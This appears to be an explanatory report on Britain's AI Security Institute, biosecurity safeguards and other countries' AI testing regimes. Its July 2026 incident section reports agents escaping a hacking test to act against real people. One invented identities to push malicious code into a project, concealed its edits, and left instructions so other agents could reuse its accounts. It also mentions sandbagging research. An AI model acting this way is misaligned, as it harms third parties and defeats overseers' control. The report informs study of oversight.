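MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has information that no AI company has. In his annual threat update on 13 October 2026, its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He added that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026).

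McCallum, who has spent 30 years in MI5, told his audience, "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation" (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). Khanna also reported that MI5 teams had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, including with drones. A year earlier, MI5 had said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for weapons research, according to Paton Walsh in *‘A new era’*.

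MI5 has publicly described real attempts to use AI in terrorism, but its statement about biological weapons is a warning about the future. When McCallum listed the threats that Britain faces "at scale" in 2026, he named arson, sabotage, cyber-attacks, coercion and violence. The absence of biological weapons from that list is only mildly reassuring, because the list covers common threats and a biological attack would be rare.

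McCallum also announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre, which MI5 set up at its headquarters in 2026. The centre produces "all-source" assessments, which combine secret intelligence with technical and public information. McCallum wants them to "separate the bluster from the realities". The centre draws on the AI Security Institute and other agencies.

This is a sensible combination because the institute knows what chatbots can be made to do, while MI5 knows something about who might try to make them do it. After a test like the one in London, the institute could tell the centre how much skill the attack required, and MI5 could consider whether anyone it was watching had that skill or had shown interest in anthrax. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, also thinks the centre makes sense.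 Her example, an AI-generated newsreader made by Islamic State supporters, is a reminder that biology will be only part of the centre's work.

### Why so little is known

A company sees only what happens on its own service. When the chikungunya platform sent a refused question to another company's model, Anthropic could not see the answer. The platform also used a service that keeps no record of conversations, which hid much of its traffic. If the scientists had downloaded an open-weight model, no company would have seen how they used it.

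Companies are also more likely to notice careless people. Anthropic thinks users who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, while skilled ones make each request look innocent. Some scientists may not know that their work has a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

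Records can also make the danger look greater than it is. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It chose the five published cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often such misuse happens. Anthropic does not present them as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

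Intelligence has a different weakness as evidence because outsiders can't check it. MI5 has good reasons to keep its sources secret, but the public then has to judge a warning mainly by the reputation of the person giving it.

The absence of attacks is also weak evidence that chatbots have not raised the risk. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Suppose, for illustration, that the world could expect one serious biological attack every 20 years without chatbots, and that chatbots have doubled the rate to one every ten. In the four years since ChatGPT appeared, the chance of no attack would be 82% at the old rate and 67% at the new one. Four years without an attack would therefore be likely even if the risk had doubled.

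Four years without an attack imply, with 95% confidence, an average rate below about 0.75 attacks a year, or one every 16 months. But most of those years involved much weaker chatbots. If we count only the last year, the limit rises to three attacks a year, which is far too high to be reassuring.

### Screening orders for DNA

A chatbot's refusal can fail without anyone noticing, so other safeguards matter. One is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories routinely buy from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen their orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

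British guidance from October 2024 recommends screening both customers and orders, but it is voluntary. According to EconoTimes, the government still described compulsory screening as an option in October 2026.

Voluntary screening leaves a gap. If nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker who picks one at random has a one in ten chance of avoiding the check, but an attacker who knows which supplier doesn't screen can avoid it every time. Compulsory screening would close this gap in Britain but not abroad. The checks also have to work against attackers who have the kind of AI help that SecureBio tested.

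But DNA screening offers very little protection against ordinary anthrax, because someone who gets hold of a natural or laboratory strain doesn't need to order its DNA. Screening would matter only if they wanted to alter the bacterium with DNA made to order. It is most useful against a virus such as smallpox, which no longer circulates and which someone would have to build from its genetic sequence.

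Controls on who may keep and handle the bacterium are therefore more relevant to anthrax, but they are weak against people with legitimate access. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 attacks had such access through his work at a biodefence laboratory, so neither a chatbot's refusal nor a check on DNA orders would have hindered him.

International law is aimed at governments. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries from making, acquiring, stockpiling or using biological weapons. It allows research for peaceful purposes, so governments face much the same difficulty as Anthropic did with the toxin researchers. A United Nations working group on strengthening the convention is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026.

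### Detection and treatment

Early detection limits the harm when prevention fails. If cases of a contagious disease double every four days, health officials who notice an outbreak 12 days sooner face an eighth as many cases (2^(12/4) = 8).

Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so this arithmetic doesn't apply. The release itself determines how many people are exposed. Detection is still very valuable, because antibiotics work best when people take them early, preferably before they fall ill. But there is little time to find the exposed people and get the medicine to them. A system that looks for rising case numbers might notice too late for many of them. Doctors who recognise the first unusual case, and laboratories that confirm it quickly, could make more difference.

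Developing a vaccine against a new contagious virus in weeks instead of a year could save a great many lives. Faster discovery would add less against anthrax, because vaccines and antibiotics for it already exist. It would matter more if somebody engineered a strain that resisted the existing drugs.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, eleven days after McCallum's speech, the British government announced an organisation that will work on these defences. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit that will use leading AI models to strengthen Britain's protection against biological threats. The lab's initial aims are to detect emerging threats earlier and to develop vaccines and treatments faster, and do not include screening DNA orders.

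The announcement gives a total of up to £300 million but describes only the government's £100 million as funding. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will contribute its models and expertise.

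Credits could be very useful to researchers searching for a vaccine or analysing signs of an outbreak. But they can't pay for a nurse or a warehouse of antibiotics, so £300 million in credits is worth less to the lab than the same amount in cash. The credits also probably cost the companies less than their stated value, because a company can supply its own model for less than it charges customers.

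It is somewhat awkward for the lab to rely on the companies whose products helped create the need for it. But they have the strongest models, and without their cooperation, their safeguards would block some of the research the lab needs to do. The Cabinet Office promises a scientific advisory committee, with details to follow, and the committee's independence from the companies will matter.

The lab's government partners may matter more than its AI partners in a case like anthrax. They include the UK Health Security Agency, which handles outbreaks in people, and the Animal and Plant Health Agency, which handles livestock diseases. These agencies could hear about an unusual infection in a person or a herd well before anyone knew whether a chatbot had been involved. AI might help them recognise the infection sooner, but they would still need people to distribute antibiotics.

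## How the institute is built: money, staff, access and powers

The AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times that the three men said AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound effects on government, jobs and national security, and that the pace had surprised even them. The heads of the companies that the institute now tests therefore helped persuade the government that it needed such a body, which may be one reason they have mostly cooperated with it.

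The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) traces the institute to a government taskforce that started work in April 2023. On 2 November 2023, at the end of a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had chaired the taskforce, stayed on as chair, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

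The institute took on some new work when it was renamed in February 2025. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, on the UK Parliament's website, the responsible minister wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and had set up a criminal misuse team there to work with the Home Office. The UK government also promised closer work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Biological weapons were part of the institute's work under both names, so the change probably made little difference to tests like the anthrax one.

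### Money and staff

The New York Times put the institute's government backing at £360 million in May 2026 but didn't give the period it covered. The money would average about £144 million a year if it covered only the two and a half years since the launch, or about £50 million a year if it had to last from then until the end of 2030.

The latest official figures don't settle the question, because they combine the institute's funding with other spending. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, announces £500 million of new money from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million is for testing advanced AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not give the institute's share, so adding the £500 million to the £360 million would be wrong.

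The staff figures are easier to reconcile. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees". The AI Security Institute claims over 100 technical staff, and in October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it had "more than 100 technical specialists" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The official figures exclude other staff, such as policy specialists, so the institute must employ more than 100 people in total. The newspaper may have reported the number of technical staff as the total, or the institute may have grown since May.

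Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. Paying 100 people the maximum would cost £14.5 million a year, well under a third of even the lower annual budget. Much of the rest presumably goes on computing and grants to outside researchers.

Many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call their time at the institute a government "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay permanently. If several of the best attackers left for industry, the institute's timed tests would take longer and the models would look safer, even if no company had improved its safeguards.

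### Teams and leaders

Davies's red team attacks safeguards. Others at the institute study hacking, chemical and biological weapons, criminal misuse, AI systems that act on their own, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The journal *Science* published one group's persuasion study, which had more than 76,000 participants. Researchers also study models that behave differently when they detect a test, or that perform below their ability.

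That last problem matters in biology because a model that answers a question about a pathogen poorly might lack the knowledge or might be withholding it. A tester who can't tell which could declare a dangerous model safe. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes the institute's methods for detecting such withholding as experimental.

The institute also builds testing software and gives it away. Governments, companies and universities use its main tool, Inspect, to run their own evaluations.

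The institute's leadership has changed since the anthrax test. In May the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Hogarth was still chair, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, was also an adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a public letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

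The institute has probably moved to another government department or is about to. Its website still puts it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the House of Commons committee that reported on AI in November oversees a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and Narayan works from the Cabinet Office.

The institute has no legal powers, but because it is inside government, it can take its worries directly to the prime minister. In November, Andy Burnham asked it to publish its letter to him. Ministers can also ask it not to publish, and it doesn't have the legal independence to ignore them.

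### How it gets access without legal power

No law requires a company to show the institute anything. The institute's access depends partly on voluntary written agreements. The British government has signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian AI company Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with the institute. Google DeepMind has a separate research partnership with it. A company could withdraw from these agreements with little consequence beyond some embarrassment.

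Companies also need to trust the testers with secrets, since an unreleased model is among the most valuable things they own. The institute has recruited from the British intelligence agencies and works with them regularly, so a company would probably be more willing to share a sensitive model with it than with a university department.

But the best reason to cooperate is that the institute is useful. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading models and found dozens of weaknesses in its biology work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Davies told The New York Times that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". For a company, the institute is a team of very good attackers who charge nothing and report their findings privately. The company can also tell customers and politicians that a government has tested its model.

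Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of how well this can work. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it withheld it from the public because of fears that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. An independent check was valuable because almost everyone else had no access to the model and had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account.

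Anthropic chose to give Britain access to the model but was not obliged to. Other governments that might have liked to test it did not get access.

In September 2026 the institute lost access to new models from the leading American developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recount that the White House had asked the companies to withhold them until US agencies finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Narayan was more discreet in his statement to Parliament on 12 October. He described weeks of work with the companies and the US government "to retain access", and confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

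Companies sometimes give testers only a few weeks with a model before its release, so a seventeen-day interruption at the wrong moment could prevent the institute from seeing the model before the public does.

Without early access, the institute could still test safeguards by buying an ordinary account on the day of release and attacking the chatbot from there. But it could no longer test the chatbot before customers could use it, and it would lose its inside view of the safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should prepare for privileged access to become less certain. Among other things, they suggest that it help set standards for private testing firms, though they warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly.

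### The criticisms

Most critics start with the institute's lack of power. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but noted that cooperation is voluntary, so a company need not provide a model before release or disclose an incident. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company doesn't, the company's view prevails. A mild form of this problem arose in April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the institute could check the final safeguards.

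The government usually replies that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them. When an MP argued in May 2026 that voluntary commitments were insufficient, the minister pointed to existing regulation and to new powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief. This approach makes sense for an AI system that reads X-rays or decides on loans, because the hospital or bank is responsible for using it properly and already answers to a regulator. It makes much less sense for a chatbot that gives someone at home a recipe for anthrax, because only the company that made the model stands between it and the user.

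Another complaint is that the institute's researchers don't learn how the leading companies train their models, so they can find dangerous knowledge in a model without learning why it is there. If they knew what a company had filtered out of the training text, they could look for gaps in the filter and better judge whether a model that answered poorly lacked the knowledge or was withholding it. The institute does get some unusual access for safeguard tests, and its partnership with Google DeepMind includes shared data. This helps, but companies choose what to share and are unlikely to include the most embarrassing information.

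The institute also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but outsiders can't tell how much. MPs also can't easily judge whether the institute is spending its money well on work they haven't seen.

The institute also has ties to industry. It advertises that its staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. He described the decision as "expensive". The New York Times reported that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. At that valuation, ignoring new shares, a stake worth £10,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth over £2 million.

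The sale removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because Hogarth no longer gains if Anthropic does well. It doesn't address friendships with people at the companies, or the possibility that a tester hopes to work for one of them later. But very few people know how to attack a leading model, and most of them have worked for the companies that build such models. If the government refused to hire them, the institute would have fewer conflicts of interest but would also find fewer jailbreaks. Rules on what staff may own and where they may work next would be better than a ban on hiring them, though such rules would also make it harder to recruit people who are already taking a large pay cut.

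The institute's dependence on AI companies for access to their models is a bigger conflict of interest than anyone's shares in those companies. Even a tester with no investments knows that a company might withhold its next model after a harsh public report. There is no good evidence that this has softened the institute's findings, and it did find serious gaps in every leading model it tested. But the pressure will exist for as long as companies give access voluntarily.

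Some critics also worry about the institute's ties to defence. After the institute changed its name, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to its partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which AI Now took as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI. AI Now argues that these uses carry serious risks because the models can be hacked. The AI Security Institute might reply that somebody has to find those weaknesses, and that its red team does. Still, a government that wants to use a model in defence has a reason to hope that the tests go well.

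### The July 2026 incident

The institute's most serious known failure came two months after the anthrax story. Its *Incident Report* (2026) gives a fairly detailed account of the failure.

The test was supposed to compare two simulated computer networks. Seven models, acting as agents that work through many steps on their own, had to break into the networks and find a protected piece of data. The institute ran the exercise 122 times. It gave the agents access to the open internet and turned off the companies' filters against hacking, because it wanted to know the most the models could do.

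In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute has found no evidence of harm from any of the 19 actions.

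On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The agents' behaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days before anyone noticed it. The institute had no system for monitoring this kind of test as it ran.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action (21%), compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are not reliable failure rates, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. That agent's actions may therefore have led to several of the nine Mythos 5 cases.

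The institute accepts much of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The institute hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. It had also judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as the models improved. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

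After the incident, the institute stopped all related tests and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It promised tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and it planned an independent review with METR. It disclosed the incident publicly on 6 August, nine days after the alert (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). By 12 October it was testing the newest models again, according to Narayan. Hacking tests had resumed by early December, when the press reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest hacking test.

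The incident casts little doubt on the anthrax test, because a chatbot that only types answers can't contact a stranger on the internet, and the two tests had different purposes. It matters more for trust in the institute. The institute asks companies for unreleased models with the filters off, and its work produces jailbreaks and dangerous answers that nobody else should have. Companies and the public therefore need it to be very good at containing them, but in July it depended partly on a volunteer who read some code carefully.

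The institute deserves credit for publishing an account that makes it look bad. No law requires it, or the companies it tests, to publish such accounts.

### Where the proposed law stands

The government has promised to change the institute's legal position before. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws, it said it intended to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers told Parliament that the legislation would also establish the institute in law, with a permanent remit. Later that year Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, independent of his department, according to Tech Monitor.

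The bill never came. When asked about statutory powers in July 2025, a minister replied that the policy was to regulate AI at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd (2025, *AI Security Institute*) gave much the same answer that October to a House of Lords question about binding regulatory functions.

The July incident reopened the argument over whether testing should be required by law. In August Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a letter to the Commons committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to any of them.

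Three proposals were in circulation by the end of the year, and they would do quite different things.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Curb the development of AI systems far beyond human ability | Introduced by a backbench MP; the government does not support it |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Give the government powers over AI that affects the cyber security of essential services | The government has promised to pass the bill, which is not yet law |
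| The Commons committee's recommendations | Fill ten gaps, including legal powers to get access to models and to halt their release | Recommendations only; the business secretary has rejected compulsory testing |

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the superintelligence bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. This one is even less likely to pass than most because the government said in September that a ban wasn't the right approach, though it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

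The cyber bill is the most likely to pass, but accounts of its AI amendment differ widely. The government tabled the amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that it would give very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that don't comply. If an energy company used a model, for example, the model's developer could fall within the law as a critical supplier. Smith also complains that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause.

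Both descriptions could be accurate, since a broad power can have a modest purpose and ministers would write the details later. But even on Smith's reading, the power exists to protect essential services from cyber-attacks, so it would be an odd power to use against a chatbot that had told a member of the public how to make anthrax.

The government has now rejected compulsory testing. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated them by law, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. He also said it is "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). According to Constantin (2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*), officials fear that the institute could lose its early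 access to American models if a new regulator were created.

Reynolds is right that Britain has no company of its own that builds leading general-purpose models, and that American companies might decide the British market isn't worth the trouble. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the European Union, where AI law is much stricter, and 7% in Britain, which has no such law. If regulation explains the whole difference, it delays or blocks about four more releases in every hundred. That is a real loss, but a much smaller one than losing access to the leading models.

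The events of September also count against his argument. Britain had no compulsory testing, yet the institute lost its access at the White House's request. Keeping testing voluntary doesn't guarantee access, though it may have made access easier to restore. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. A company would then have to choose between paying for a test and losing its British customers, and for most companies the test would be much cheaper. The threat of losing customers would be weaker if the US government told companies to refuse testing.

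In 2024 Kyle promised to make companies submit models for testing and to give the institute a permanent legal existence, with the right to publish its findings without a minister's approval. Reynolds's objection applies only to the first promise, which might drive some companies away. The second would require nothing of them. As of early December 2026 the institute has neither, and no government bill before Parliament would provide them.

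## What other governments have taken from the British model

In its feature on the anthrax test, The New York Times reported that the institute's work was "becoming a blueprint for other governments". Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed similar bodies, and the Trump administration was considering rules, with "some similarities" to the British approach, for vetting AI models. Olivia Shen, who runs a technology programme at the University of Sydney's United States Studies Centre, called the institute a template.

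A government could copy Britain by setting up an expert testing body, asking companies for voluntary access to models before release, or adopting the institute's methods. Similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, because governments worried about the same few companies may well have the same idea independently. A visit, an agreement or a shared tool is better evidence, particularly if it came before the other government decided what to do.

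### Expert testing bodies

Australia is the feature's best example. In 2025 Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, went there to meet government leaders. Late that year the Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute that would monitor and evaluate new AI technologies and work directly with regulators, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Australia forms new institute to strengthen AI safety*.

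The order of events fits the claim that Australia learned from Britain, but Australia had already supported bodies of this kind before Leung's visit. It signed a joint statement backing them in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted. The visit may therefore have influenced the new institute's design more than the decision to create it. Shen helped organise the visit, so she knows more about it than most people, but she also has a reason to think it mattered.

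The feature reported slightly too early that Australia had opened its centre. On 25 May 2026, the day after the feature appeared, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the centre as "currently being established".

The memorandum that ministers signed in Canberra that day is firmer evidence of influence than the visit. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will share what they learn about AI capabilities, work on good testing practice and may exchange staff. The Australian ministers called the British institute "world-leading" (Ayres and Charlton, in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*). Praise at a signing doesn't prove much, but staff exchanges could be very useful to a new institute. The memorandum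 can't give Australia access to the models, because the companies decide who gets it.

Canada is a less well-known case, but the evidence for it is good. AISI announced a partnership with the Canadian institute in May 2024, about six months before that institute formally opened.

The American institute is almost exactly as old as the British one. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it in London on 1 November 2023, the day before Sunak launched his. The Americans could look at the British taskforce that preceded the institute, which had been at work since April, but Sunak had promised the institute itself only six days before Harris's announcement, and they can hardly have planned their own in that time. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name four months after the British one did.

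The New York Times put CAISI's funding at about $10 million for 2026. The British institute gets perhaps 7 to 19 times as much a year, depending on how many years its £360 million covers. CAISI can, however, call on better-funded American agencies for help.

The Asian institutes resemble the British one mainly in purpose. Japan set up its institute in February 2024, three months after Britain, while Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. India and China each built a network out of existing institutions. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes such bodies as the first global institutional model for governing AI. Britain can fairly claim to have helped start this trend, but a shared name doesn't mean each country has a team that could do what the London testers did.

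### Voluntary access before release

By February 2024, Britain was testing models before their release, according to a progress report AISI published that month. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given American government testers access to models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have followed (James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida).

The two governments developed this practice partly together. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. By the end of the year they had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This is good evidence of British influence, though it doesn't show which side learned more from the other.

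CAISI's agreements with developers cover biology and chemical weapons as well as hacking, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CAISI could therefore run a test like the one in London.

Three days before the feature appeared, President Trump declined to sign a version of the rules it mentioned, telling reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI (PBS). *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) is the executive order he signed on 2 June. In its opening section, he still rejected "overly burdensome regulation".

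Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes how the review should work. Government agencies develop a classified test of how good models are at hacking and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its new model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as organisations that need to protect important infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose these partners together.

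This resembles the British model in that specialists examine a model before release and the company takes part voluntarily. But the British institute studies several kinds of danger and publishes some of its findings, whereas the American threshold is secret and concerns only hacking. A chatbot that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking might not qualify as a covered model, even if it would give anyone a recipe for anthrax. In that case, CAISI would have to examine it under its separate agreements.

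Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, points out that the order creates a good deal of administrative structure for a voluntary scheme, with the National Security Agency running the classified tests. Britain's institute works with the intelligence agencies but is part of a civilian department.

There is no public evidence that British officials influenced the order. The more obvious cause is Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) identifies as the trigger. American officials may well have read the British institute's findings on Mythos, but being influenced by those findings would be different from copying the British approach.

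### When voluntary access stopped looking voluntary

On 12 June, ten days after the order and three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos. Governments normally use such controls to keep sensitive technology from going abroad. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models, so Americans lost access too. The models returned on 1 July.

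OpenAI was more careful with its next release, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and its chief executive called this "bad news". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but its main objection is that nobody outside the government can check. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so a safety decision about the company's models could be a punishment or look like one.

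The order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. The export controls didn't really test this argument, because they relied on existing powers and lasted only 19 days.

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing to get information about it (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). As Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out, the public doesn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so these are not two independent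 opinions.)

An American system that resembles the British one can also weaken the British one if it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, Britain's institute lost access to new American models for 17 days at the White House's request. The dispute reached the House of Commons after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

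The biggest difference is that in Britain the company decides whether to release a model, whatever the institute has found, whereas in June the American government made that decision. It did so without published rules on when it would use this power or how a company could object.

Three proposals in Congress would put such powers on a legal footing, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None was law on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

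- **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan): would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff): would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft with one Republican backer): would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

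All three go well beyond the British system. Schiff's proposal is closest to what happened to GPT-5.6, but it would at least give companies a written law and a regulator whose decisions they could dispute.

### Shared methods

British influence is easiest to document in the methods governments use. Other governments use Inspect, the testing software the institute has given away since April 2024. In June 2026 the institute also released parts of the engineering behind its tests.

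Common methods matter because small differences in a test can change the result. In the bookshop example, a government that stopped after 100 attempts would probably not hear the murderer's name, while one that made 3,000 probably would. Two honest tests of the same chatbot could therefore reach opposite conclusions. The institute found a similar problem with AI agents, whose measured abilities change when testers allow them more computing power.

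Governments try to settle such questions through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026. In a joint exercise in 2025, testers from several countries examined how to test AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The network's members influence one another, so Britain can't take credit for everything they agree on.

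Britain and the United States have kept testing models together despite their other differences. In July 2026 the institute and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Britain and Germany made a less concrete agreement in a joint statement on 30 June, promising to work together on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. The statement shows that Germany values the cooperation, but not that it has copied anything from Britain.

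France took a different route to cooperation. Since February 2024, the British institute's partner there has been Inria, a national computer science research institute that long predates AI safety institutes. A country can therefore share in the research without setting up its own version of the British institute.

### The European Union's legal duties

The European Union requires testing by law, whereas Britain relies on voluntary testing. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The companies must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Under the act as passed, the European Commission gained powers in August 2026 to demand access to a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover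 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers test for dangerous abilities? | No | No federal law requires it | Yes, for the most capable general models |
| Can the government insist on testing a model? | No | Not under the June order | Yes |
| Can the government stop a release? | Not under any AI law | It used export controls to withdraw two models | Yes, if the model breaks the rules or poses a serious risk |

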